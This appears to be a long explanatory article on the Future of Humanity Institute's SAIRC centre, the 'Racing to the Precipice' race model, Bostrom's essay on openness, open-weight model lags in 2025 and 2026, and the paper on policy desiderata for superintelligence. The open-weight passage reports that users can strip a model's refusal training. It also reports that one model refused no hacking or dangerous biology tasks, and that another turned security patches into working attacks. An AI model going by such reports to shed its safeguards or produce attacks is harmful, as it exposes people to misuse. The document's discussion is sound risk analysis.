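SAIRC is easy to confuse with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which also linked Oxford and Cambridge, involved Bostrom, and received its funding five months later. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, gave Cambridge £10 million over ten years, about ten times SAIRC's grant. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*, explains that he and others developed the proposal at CSER but intended the centre to be separate. The philosopher Huw Price led it from Cambridge, with the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy. Bostrom headed the Oxford branch, and Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley, also had branches.

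The Leverhulme Centre covered autonomous weapons and different kinds of intelligence as well as the long-term risks that SAIRC studied. It also offered about ten postdoctoral posts, and Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped that a ten-year grant would let talented people expect lasting careers in the field, which a three-year grant could not do. Bostrom said in the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) that the new money was a chance for FHI to expand its own research.

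### How the name disappeared

FHI was still using SAIRC's name for current work in early 2017, when its annual review looked ahead to the February workshop. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Quarterly Update (July 2017)* (2017) mentions the unfinished report on AI and security but not the centre. When the report came out in February 2018, it acknowledged a grant from FLI and listed FHI and CSER as separate institutions. SAIRC did not appear in the acknowledgements or affiliations.

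No announcement of SAIRC's closure is known. In text added to Kumar's page in 2018, FLI still described SAIRC in the present tense but called the Governance of AI Program the main research programme to have evolved from it. By January 2019 that group was called the Center for the Governance of AI, as its *About us* page shows. FLI's funding was for three years at most, so the money had probably run out by then. FHI's web page for SAIRC was still online on 7 April 2024, nine days before the institute closed.

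Several promised outputs are hard to trace. Kumar lists early drafts by Andrew Snyder-Beattie on warning shots (smaller accidents that might alert the world to a danger) and by Ord on AI arms races, as well as Sandberg's research agenda on information hazards. Kumar also says that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had accepted Ord's paper on the atomic bomb. The grant records do not show what happened to any of these, and they may have appeared later under other titles.

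The proposal's central promise had apparently not been met three years later. In the 2018 text, Jade Leung, a researcher in the Governance of AI Program, said the team did not yet have policy recommendations robust and concrete enough for the near term, because the uncertainties were too great. By then FHI had given governments specific advice, in Finland and at Westminster, but through the Global Priorities Project.

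Cooperation with Cambridge continued after the joint centre ended. In 2021, Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh issued a joint statement on behalf of FHI and CSER about the British government's new National AI Strategy. They welcomed its commitments on AI safety research and asked ministers to fund them. Both Cambridge centres have outlasted FHI, and the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Our Research* lists them among its three research centres. The two share a team on AI risk whose past work, according to CSER's *Research Associate in AI risk and foresight (Fixed Term)*, includes scenarios for the malicious use of AI.

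## Do races and openness make advanced AI more dangerous?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each tempted to save time by skimping on safety. It began as an FHI technical report, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016. A later long policy essay by Bostrom, one of the papers credited to the SAIRC grant, considered whether sharing AI research would leave the competitors in such a race closer together.

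### How the race model works

Each team has a capability, c, which stands for its skill and resources. Capability is equally likely to take any value from 0 to a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. If the winner's safety level is s, its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

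In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how much a team can improve its chance of winning by cutting corners. Going from complete safety to none adds only 1 to a team's score, which hardly matters if capabilities range up to 10 but can decide almost any race if they range up to 0.5. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

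Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9, both know this, and enmity is 1. If the stronger team chooses a safety of 0.5, it scores 0.7. The weaker team can beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which gives it almost a 20% chance of success instead of the zero it gets if its rival wins. The stronger team therefore has to lower its safety to 0.3. It then scores 0.9, which the weaker team could match only by taking no precautions and causing a certain disaster. The stronger team wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

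With enmity at 0.5, the stronger team can keep its safety at 0.6. The weaker team would have to cut its safety to 0.3 to catch up, and winning at that level is worth 0.3 to it. Letting the stronger team win is also worth 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), so it gains nothing by taking the extra risk. The chance of disaster falls to 40%. In general, the leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, capped at 1.

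### Rivals, enmity and information

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* also give the average risk over all the capabilities that chance might hand out. With µ set at 2, they produce these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
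| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Reducing enmity between teams never increases the danger in the model, and Armstrong and colleagues suggested doing so by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. If µ (the importance of capability) is 6 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

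In the model, more information about capabilities surprisingly makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability gains little from a small cut in safety, because its rivals could be anywhere on the scale, and it bears the added risk even when it would have won without the cut. A team that learns it is weak has less to lose, since it would seldom win by being careful. When all capabilities are public, a leader with a rival close behind knows that a small cut could decide the race. Some leaders also learn that they are far enough ahead to take full precautions, but on average this does not offset the added danger from close races.

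Full disclosure can still be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. With two teams, µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 56% to 42% when teams also know each other's capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to knowing nothing, because nobody could tell how hard AI would be to build. That is no longer true, because public test scores now rank the leading companies' models.

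### What happens when the assumptions change

The model assumes that teams choose their level of safety once and can't react to each other afterwards. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops that assumption. In it, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

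The results depend on the size of that risk. In one example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. If the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5, firms that start level with safety won't stay level with it permanently. Above 1, unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between those values, firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. At 0.9, a leader whose rival never slows earns 0.3396 by holding back for a while and 0.3448 by racing, so it races. Two evenly matched firms would both earn more by holding back together.

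Information has the opposite effect here. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities until they deploy them, they found that restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint may survive only if that delay is short. The two results are compatible because a team in the 2013 model can use information only to decide how much risk to take, whereas firms that meet repeatedly can also use it to check that others are holding back. Companies that release new models every few months seem closer to the second situation. Racing may also make this checking harder, since *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it encourages secrecy.

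Other models relax the assumption of a single prize. In *To regulate or not* (2019) and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), development takes many rounds, and teams earn income in each round in proportion to their speed. A careless team that works twice as fast as its careful rival takes two-thirds of that income and avoids the cost of precautions, so teams are tempted to cut corners even without a final prize. In the 2019 model, the risk falls on the careless team itself, whereas in the FHI model a disaster wipes out everyone's payoff, including that of teams that took every precaution.

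*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the loss from coming second as equal to the winner's advantage. It also adds luck, so the stronger of two countries is no longer certain to win. If the advantage is small enough, a moratorium can be in a country's own interest. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which the number of competitors still matters, because splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

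The assumption that safety only slows a team down is harder to test, because it is also built into these later models. If customers avoid unreliable systems, some precautions would help a company compete, and the FHI model would overstate the danger. The model could also understate the danger, because any team in it can have complete safety by giving up one point of its score. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that safety research needs time with systems at each level of capability, and that a race shortens that time. If so, a team might be unable to make its system safe enough at the end, however cautious it was by then.

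The percentages are therefore not forecasts. The finding that close, hostile races are dangerous holds up better than the finding about information, which depends heavily on the assumption that each team chooses only once.

### Bostrom's case for and against openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) used "openness" mainly to mean publishing scientific ideas and source code promptly and for free. He also considered other things a project might share, and judged them differently.

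| What a project shares | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Scientific ideas and algorithms | Beneficial in the near term, but could tighten the race when advanced AI is close |
| Source code | The same, and developers who reuse code may also copy its flaws |
| Data | Similar to code, with the added need to protect privacy; many data sets are useful for only one application |
| Safety techniques | "Unambiguously good", provided they don't reveal too much else |
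| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed: society can prepare better, but the race may intensify |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally welcome, because it builds trust and favours projects with widely shared aims |

The near-term case for openness is mostly economic. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so more people can use it if it is free. Openness might weaken the incentive to invest in research, but Bostrom thought several incentives would survive. A company that has an idea first can profit before others copy it, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. He concluded that a single developer's decision to be more open would probably speed up AI development, but that the effect of a general rule of openness was unclear. He expected faster progress to do more good than harm in the short and medium term, despite military uses, surveillance and lost jobs.

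For the long term, he distinguished the control problem from the political problem of getting the people who control AI to use it for the common good. He expected openness to have a modest effect on the speed of development, and worried more that it would make the race closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them will be near the front.

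He gave the example of a control method that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI is working. A developer with a year's lead has time for that work, but one with a month's lead must skip it or let a less careful rival go first. Developers face the same choice if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. In a large enough group of competitors, at least one will probably go ahead without safeguards, a problem related to what Bostrom and others call the unilateralist's curse.

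Openness also makes it less likely that one small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself, which was one of OpenAI's stated reasons for favouring it. Bostrom saw this as an advantage but doubted that power would necessarily spread to ordinary people. If computing power becomes the scarce resource, influence will go to those who are already rich and powerful, while a small group might supply the last step if all that is missing is an idea.

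He illustrated the second possibility with a toy model. Suppose a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding any one key idea in a given period, and ten researchers working together have a 65% chance. If the lone researcher and the team must each find three ideas, the team is 276 times as likely to succeed. If open research has already supplied two of them, the team is only 6.5 times as likely to find the third.

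Spreading power also makes a singleton less likely, and Bostrom thought this could be catastrophic. With many independent powers, somebody may eventually use a weapon against which there is no affordable defence. Competing owners could also multiply digital minds, which may have moral status, until the minds earned only enough to keep running. He was not persuaded that many AIs would keep one another in check, since AIs built from the same code could all fail in the same way.

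Openness can also make AI safer, because outsiders can find safety problems that insiders miss. Bostrom pointed out that it is easier to fool oneself about a system's safety than about its abilities, which tests soon reveal. Openness might also work as a promise to share the gains, leaving rivals with less reason to rush. But that promise is not credible if a project can start open to get the near-term benefits and close later.

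Bostrom called his conclusions "tentative and preliminary". He judged a closer race to be negative on balance from the standpoint of someone mainly concerned with existential risk. Someone who puts people alive today first might reasonably prefer more openness, because it could bring AI's benefits sooner and spread them more widely. Bostrom favoured partial openness, in which outsiders can help with safety and supervise a project's plans without receiving all its technical details. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted that safety researchers disagreed on the question when Bostrom's draft was circulating, and that there was a widespread fear of concentrating power over AI in a few hands.

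### Open-weight models in 2025 and 2026

The current debate about openness is mostly about releasing model weights, which are not on Bostrom's list. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, but the developer may still keep the training data and methods secret. Releasing weights therefore gives others a finished capability without necessarily explaining how to build the next one.

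The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the first public closed model to reach its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026.

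Other tests show a longer lag. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison from around spring 2026, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. The longer figure may be more accurate, because developers may tune their models to public tests. For hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a gap of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's October estimate for hacking is at the upper end of that range.

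By Raschka's figures, if a leader stopped for Bostrom's six months, freely downloadable models would catch up about halfway through, assuming they kept improving at the same rate. The real lead could be longer, because companies may have stronger models that they haven't released. Even without open weights, the leader would still have closed competitors to worry about. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when the model launched in October, it scored 55 on one index, where the top closed model scored 58 and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were tied at 53. The race was therefore already close among companies that keep their weights secret. OpenAI now keeps its weights secret too, although Bostrom had described openness as part of its brand, which supports his doubts about reversible promises.

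Critics of open weights talk more about misuse than about racing. A company can monitor a closed model, ban users or withdraw it. AISI points out that the company permanently loses these options once the weights are public, and that users can often remove a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Some models seem to have little of this training to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the hacking or dangerous biology tasks it received. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) showed that GLM-5.2's successor could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

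Advocates of open-weight models emphasize their benefits, many of which AISI also accepts. Users can run the models privately, adapt them and rely on them not to change. Some safety research is impossible without access to the weights. Open models can also be much cheaper, which helps attackers as well as those defending against them. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost $1.19 with an open model from DeepSeek and about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, although the DeepSeek model got less far.

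The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in autumn 2026 that critics had exaggerated the danger, and that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Claude Mythos, the model Anthropic restricted in April, had leaked. He thought a leak would have sped up an existing rise in attacks. A wave of serious security flaws that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept to his view but admitted he was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period. He stressed that finding a flaw is only one step in a successful attack, and took the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working. His optimism depends on defenders fixing flaws quickly enough, and the disclosures were too recent to show whether they can.

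## What should policy for superintelligence aim at?

The race model and the essay on openness each dealt with one part of the problem. Bostrom also wrote a paper with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, of FHI's Governance of AI Program, on what good policy for superintelligence would look like as a whole. They listed desiderata, qualities that any good policy should have, and gave a reason for each, but they didn't propose a policy themselves.

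The first version was a working paper, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016). They revised it in 2018 and renamed it *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI: A Vector Field Approach*. It was published under that title as a chapter in the collection *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020).

A reader's summary, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, lists the main changes between the paper's 2016 and 2018 versions. The first version contained only a hint of the vector field idea. Its "Mode" group of desiderata had one entry, "Responsibility and wisdom", which became three entries under "Process". The tone also became more cautious. In the 2016 abstract, Bostrom and colleagues wrote that superintelligence "could plausibly be developed in the coming decades or century". By 2018 they called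 it a speculative prospect and simply assumed it, adding that readers who rejected the assumption could treat the paper as an intellectual exercise.

### The vector field method

Bostrom and colleagues asked how superintelligence should change a person's priorities, whatever those are to begin with. They wanted conclusions that people with different politics could use, whereas writers on policy often argue for one moral standard, or assume one and work out what follows. If someone gives a goal the weight X today, they should give it the weight f(X) in the special circumstances, Y, that superintelligence would bring. The function f depends on Y, and ideally it is simple and covers a wide range of political positions.

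To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a socialist gives economic equality a weight of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a libertarian gives it 0.2. If f adds 0.1, they move to 0.9 and 0.3. They disagree as much as before, but both now want more equality. They might support the same change in policy without either converting the other, as long as they agree about the circumstances and what follows from them.

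In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space, like the wind arrows on a weather map. Here the points are political positions, and the arrows show which way each should move. The comparison is loose because Bostrom and colleagues put no numbers on the arrows. They also allowed for a more complicated f, under which some kinds of inequality stop mattering and others matter more.

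The method fails if every ideology responds to the circumstances in its own way, because f is then only a "lookup table" with a separate entry for each position, and the analyst has to go back to examining one standard at a time. Bostrom and colleagues also excluded patterns that nobody would want as general policy. For example, "attack each other more" would not count as a desideratum even if superintelligence gave each of two rivals a stronger reason to attack the other.

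They found twelve that passed, and did not claim that the list was complete.

| Group | Special circumstance | Desideratum |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Technology could advance very far, very fast | Expeditious progress |
| Efficiency | AI could cause destruction, even human extinction | AI safety |
| Efficiency | Failures of global coordination could be catastrophic | Conditional stabilization |
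| Efficiency | Change could outrun institutions | Non-turbulence |
| Allocation | Everybody bears the risk, including people with no part in the project | Universal benefit |
| Allocation | Vast wealth could make generosity very cheap | Epsilon-magnanimity |
| Allocation | Wealth and power could shift drastically, and nobody knows who will gain | Continuity |
| Population | Digital minds could suffer | Mind crime prevention |
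| Population | Digital minds could multiply very quickly | Population policy |
| Process | The problems are new, deep and technical | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding |
| Process | Events could move faster than governments | Speed and decisiveness |
| Process | AI could undermine accepted principles, such as consent | Adaptability |

### Efficiency

Few people oppose efficiency, so the argument here is about how much more there would be to gain or lose with superintelligence. Superintelligence could do scientific research itself and bring technological maturity much closer. That would give access to the cosmic endowment and allow great improvements in health, lifespan and the quality of experience. Expeditious progress therefore requires both that civilization eventually reach this potential and that it do so soon enough for people alive now to enjoy some of it.

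The second part could matter a great deal to anyone who wants to live a very long time, since a cure for ageing might follow soon after superintelligence. But Bostrom and colleagues noted that people who care little about their distant future might want superintelligence to arrive only when they are "at death's door", because its arrival could briefly raise the risk of dying.

For AI safety, they suggested judging a policy by the amount and quality of the safety effort it would produce. Safety techniques should not add too much expense or delay, or reduce performance too much, because developers would then not use them. Non-turbulence depends on how well institutions adapt to change. Countries often take years or decades to agree on international norms, so if AI advances faster than that, governments might rush through bad rules or apply good ones too late.

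Conditional stabilization is the most drastic item on the list. Bostrom and colleagues described several ways a failure to coordinate might end in catastrophe. Superintelligence could help someone invent a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build. Developers might race and neglect safety, as in the FHI model. Countries might also compete by abolishing protections for digital workers, since countries that kept them would lose business.

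The desideratum is that someone be able to take drastic measures in time if catastrophe would follow without them. That might mean establishing a singleton, closely monitoring the whole world, or suppressing dangerous technology and scientific knowledge. It could also mean favouring a path on which one actor gains a decisive lead and can use it to stabilize the world. Bostrom developed the case for global surveillance in a later paper.

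Anyone who considers such a catastrophe unlikely can still accept the if–then statement. But the means of stabilization would have to exist before anyone knew whether the condition held, so preparing for the catastrophe has drawbacks even if it never comes.

### Allocation

Bostrom and colleagues argued that everyone should share in the benefits of superintelligence because everyone would bear the existential risk of building it. They gave the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If a company elsewhere builds superintelligence, she is exposed to the risk without having agreed to the project or taken part in it. They argued that fairness therefore entitles her to a share of the benefits if it goes well.

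They generalized this into a Risk Compensation Principle. When one party's activities put others at risk, policymakers should consider compensating those others for the risk itself, without waiting to see whether harm occurs. The principle matters most where compensation afterwards would be impossible because the victim would be dead or the culprit bankrupt. It also needs limits, because experiments and innovations often benefit outsiders. If innovators had to pay for the risks they impose but earned nothing for those benefits, they might innovate too little.

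People can be compensated for a risk of extinction only by a payment in advance or a share of the gains after success. Bostrom and colleagues relied on the second but didn't explain how to calculate a fair amount. Receiving a share is also not the same as consenting, since the girl still has no say in whether anyone takes the risk. FHI researchers later worked on the windfall clause, one way of sharing such gains.

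Continuity is a response to two kinds of upheaval: "concentration", in which wealth or power becomes more unequal, and "permutation", in which people's future rank depends less on their present one. Bostrom and colleagues did not predict either, but thought extreme forms of both were more likely than in ordinary times. Capital is more unequally distributed than wages, and AI that replaces workers would increase capital's share of income. The first superintelligence might give its owner control of everything. Rapid change could also ruin careful investors, who cannot buy shares in a secret start-up or move their money fast enough. A regime with automated police and surveillance could survive without public support.

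They also adapted the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls in which people choose principles for society without knowing their own place in it. In 2018 people really were in a similar position, because nobody knew who would build superintelligence, or when. An extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so it makes sense to agree in advance to share the gains, as a kind of insurance. The same reasoning applies to power. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none, though the average is one life in both cases.

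This argument has weakened since then, because those who expect to win have less reason to protect themselves against losing. By late 2026 a few companies, most of them American, led the field.

### Epsilon-magnanimity

Epsilon-magnanimity, named after the Greek letter mathematicians often use for a tiny positive quantity, means devoting at least a tiny share of a vast fortune to worthwhile things that cost little by comparison. Giving away 0.1% of national income rather than nothing makes little difference if the country is poor, but an enormous difference if it is so rich that 0.1% would give everyone on Earth an excellent life. Raising the rich country's gift to 1% or 10% may then add little. Bostrom and colleagues argued that the priority in such a world is to make sure generosity doesn't fall to zero.

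They worked through an example in which 5% of world output would pay everyone alive $40,000 a year. For the 7.6 billion people of 2018, that comes to $304 trillion, so the world economy would have to produce about $6 quadrillion a year. In 2017 it produced $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion adjusted for price differences between countries. It would have to grow to roughly 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings.

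Over the past century, output per person has doubled about every 35 years. At that rate, six doublings would take a little over two centuries. Robin Hanson expects much faster growth once computers can run emulated human brains. The economy might then double every year or even every month, so six doublings would take six years or six months. In 2017, 5% of world output would have given each person only about $530.

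The calculation is sound but covers only the income. Bostrom and colleagues imagined the same 5% also paying for superb healthcare and entertainment, which would require a larger economy or very cheap services. Paying the same income from only 0.1% of output would also require more growth, with the economy doubling about twelve times.

In another of their examples, a planner cares mostly about people who want cheap meat and slightly about animals. While the country is poor, the planner allows factory farming. As the country grows richer, more expensive meat becomes less of a hardship, and at some point the planner acts against factory farming. A planner who cares less about animals acts later, and one who doesn't care about them at all never acts. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, a planner who cares a hundredth as much waits until the economy is a hundred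 times larger, which takes between six and seven more doublings.

This makes f unusual in that, with enough wealth, every weight above zero has nearly the same effect, while a weight of zero still has none. It is also the best case for the vector field method, because people who disagree greatly about how much animals matter can still accept the same outcome.

Bostrom and colleagues gave three reasons for wanting such a future. Many people would prefer it to the alternatives. It is also wise if we are unsure which values are correct, since satisfying a doubtful claim would take almost no resources. Finally, many of us already feel some duty to be generous. Such a future could come about because many actors with different values each keep some influence, or because a single very powerful actor happens to be kind.

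The argument covers only values that a limited amount of resources can satisfy and that few people oppose for other reasons. It doesn't apply to someone who wants to be richer than everybody else, or to someone who wants as many happy lives as possible and could always use more resources to create them. If two religions claim the same holy place, growth cannot satisfy both.

Bostrom returned to the idea after FHI had closed, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025), a proposal for governing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He calculated that a slightly generous person who owned 1,000 galaxies could give every living person ten solar systems by giving away 0.1% of them. But he cautioned that states, charities and philanthropists might behave differently after such a transformation, and that distant galaxies may not seem real enough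 to reassure a rival considering desperate measures now.

### Population

A "mind crime" is a computation that is morally wrong because of what happens inside it, whatever its effect on the outside world. The obvious example is a program that contains a conscious mind and makes it suffer. Bostrom and colleagues gave several reasons to expect people to overlook mind crimes.

Digital minds would be new, and concern for them may seem silly, as the first laws against cruelty to animals did to many people. A mind inside a chip may have no face or voice to show distress with. It may be unclear what counts as mistreatment, because some digital minds might not be bothered by things that would hurt a human, and others might have interests in dignity or political participation. Finally, digital minds could be so easy to copy that a great deal of suffering occurs in a few minutes.

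Sentient digital minds could be mistreated without anyone intending it. Developers create large numbers of AI agents during training, for example by setting many versions of a system against one another. Bostrom and colleagues thought it quite unclear how sophisticated such agents could become before some of them were conscious. Animals have some moral status without human-level intelligence, so the problem might arise long before superintelligence. The desideratum is to avoid or minimize such mistreatment, but without a reliable test for sentience, a regulator couldn't tell whether a policy was working. Bostrom later wrote more about what people would owe to digital minds.

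Population policy would be necessary even if nobody mistreated digital minds. In rich countries the state supports children whose parents cannot, which is affordable because each person can have only so many. If a parent could create a million children in an afternoon, the system would collapse. Society would have to limit the creation of new minds or risk a world in which vast numbers of minds work as hard as possible for bare subsistence and die when they stop being profitable. Bostrom and colleagues preferred limits, which might require anyone who wanted to create a mind to first set aside enough money to support it.

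Copying digital minds also threatens democracy. Suppose one digital mind and all its copies can vote, and each makes one new copy a day. After 27 days there are 134 million of them, enough to outvote 100 million humans. If copies share the original's opinions, making more of them is a way to buy votes. Bostrom and colleagues argued that a democracy must therefore accept one of three things.

1. It denies equal votes to some persons, even digital minds that are equivalent to humans in function and experience.
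2. It restricts the creation of new persons who would qualify for the vote.
3. It lets voting power depend on who can and will pay for copies, which wastes money and pushes aside everyone else.

They discussed two versions of the first option. In one, votes pass down within families, and anyone who creates a new person has to share their vote with that person. A mind and its 999 copies would each have a thousandth of a vote. Copying then brings no advantage, but the rule applies to biological children too, so a couple with three children might have two votes among the five of them. The other version is Hanson's proposal to give faster minds more votes. That would stop anyone from gaining votes by running huge numbers of slow, cheap copies, but it would favour minds rich enough to run fast.

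The trilemma depends on the principle of one person, one vote, and on the assumption that each copy is a separate person. Someone who regarded all the copies as one person would see no injustice in giving them a single vote. That view becomes harder to defend once the copies have lived apart for years and no longer agree.

### Process

The last group concerns how decisions are made and who is fit to make them. Bostrom and colleagues defined wisdom as the ability to "reliably get the most important things at least approximately right". Decision-makers would need wisdom because old assumptions might no longer apply. They would also need enough technical knowledge to choose between experts who disagree.

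Under "speed and decisiveness", Bostrom and colleagues wanted governments to be able to change constitutions quickly and impose global arrangements faster than countries now negotiate treaties. They added in brackets that an alternative was to slow the technology down so that slower institutions could cope.

Adaptability is the ability to rethink principles that AI may undermine. Consent makes many actions acceptable that would otherwise be wrong, but it would mean little if a "super-persuader" could talk almost anyone into almost anything. People might then need an AI adviser of their own before their consent counted. Political participation would need rethinking too. It informs government and ensures that politicians hear different interests, but a superintelligence might do both without elections. Participation might still be valuable in itself, or it might come to seem perverse if voters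 only made things worse for themselves. Bostrom and colleagues offered these as examples of what might need re-examination, without committing to an answer.

One commenter on the notes was much more pessimistic about governments, arguing that developers who expect either immortality or extinction within five years will not fear prison, and that an inspector with a checklist couldn't tell a safe project from a dangerous one. This is a good argument for technical understanding, but it also suggests that governments may be unable to acquire enough.

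### Do the goals conflict?

Speed and safety can conflict, and the method gives little help when they do. If superintelligence should make everyone care more about both, a government that must choose between them still needs to know how much more weight to give each. Bostrom and colleagues left the balance between speed and safety, the two parts of what they called expeditious progress, to each actor's values. A ten-year delay for safety hardly matters to a civilization that may last for billions of years, but it matters very much to someone with nine years to live.

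Continuity fits badly with equality, because a policy that limits both concentration and permutation keeps the distribution of wealth close to today's, in which, by Bostrom's figures, the richest 1% own almost half. Universal benefit and epsilon-magnanimity would guarantee the poorest a minimum without reducing the inequality above it. Bostrom and colleagues noted that a random swap of positions would on average benefit the poor, but replied that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons want less inequality, not a few poor people changing places with the rich. That reply is fair, but it gives an egalitarian no reason to want the present order to continue.

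The conflict between stabilization and liberty is more serious, because surveillance could be both a threat and a remedy. In the discussion of continuity, automated surveillance is one of the things that could let a small group seize a larger share of wealth and power, but global surveillance is a possible remedy under conditional stabilization. The power to make rapid constitutional changes would be just as useful to a usurper. In the notes, the writer thought global surveillance seemed terrible on the face of it, wondered whether it was premature to turn to it straight away, and suggested there must be more granular ways to think about it.

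Bostrom and colleagues wanted a strong proposal to satisfy every desideratum "to a high degree", though this may be impossible. The list is more useful as a set of questions to ask about a proposal. For example, a global surveillance plan that does nothing to prevent a dictatorship fails on continuity, no matter how well it stabilizes the world.

### Is the method neutral?

Bostrom and colleagues claimed only to be "somewhat neutral" among the views and interests of influential actors. That leaves out people without influence, though the goal of universal benefit includes some of them. Overall, Bostrom and colleagues wanted a future that is inclusive and considerate to beings of all kinds, and someone who thinks only humans matter would reject part of that aim.

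Several of the arguments also depend on a person's values and beliefs. The argument for universal benefit applies to the extent that someone cares about fairness, and the argument for continuity to the extent that someone dislikes upheaval. A person who considers the existing order deeply unjust might welcome upheaval and therefore oppose continuity. Expeditious progress has no appeal for someone who thinks people should not build superintelligence at all.

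In the notes, the writer took the method to mean that facts matter separately from values. A commenter objected that this was too hasty, because the same facts may matter in very different ways to someone who thinks about material consumption and someone who thinks about dignity and relationships. If so, f begins to look like a lookup table for some goals, even if it works well for others, such as safety.

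A more modest way to cooperate is an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. *Bridging the Gap* (2021), which cites the desiderata paper, argues for one on AI policy. Such an agreement requires a specific measure, and Bostrom and colleagues did not propose one. Their approach could come first and help people find measures worth discussing.

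The writer of the notes found the desiderata reasonable and simple and had few objections to them, but was unsure what the paper was for. The writer guessed that Bostrom had written down the obvious implications of *Superintelligence* as a new policy group was starting under Dafoe. The writer also thought the points about allocation and process would apply to any technological revolution, while those about efficiency and population depended more on the details of AI.

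### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Bostrom and colleagues left concrete proposals to later research. Several now exist, and slowing the technology down, which they had set aside, has become a major demand. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not yet exist.

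Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed five elements for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies with access like that of employees, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and government pacing of the most advanced AI. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also revealed a training delay at the company.

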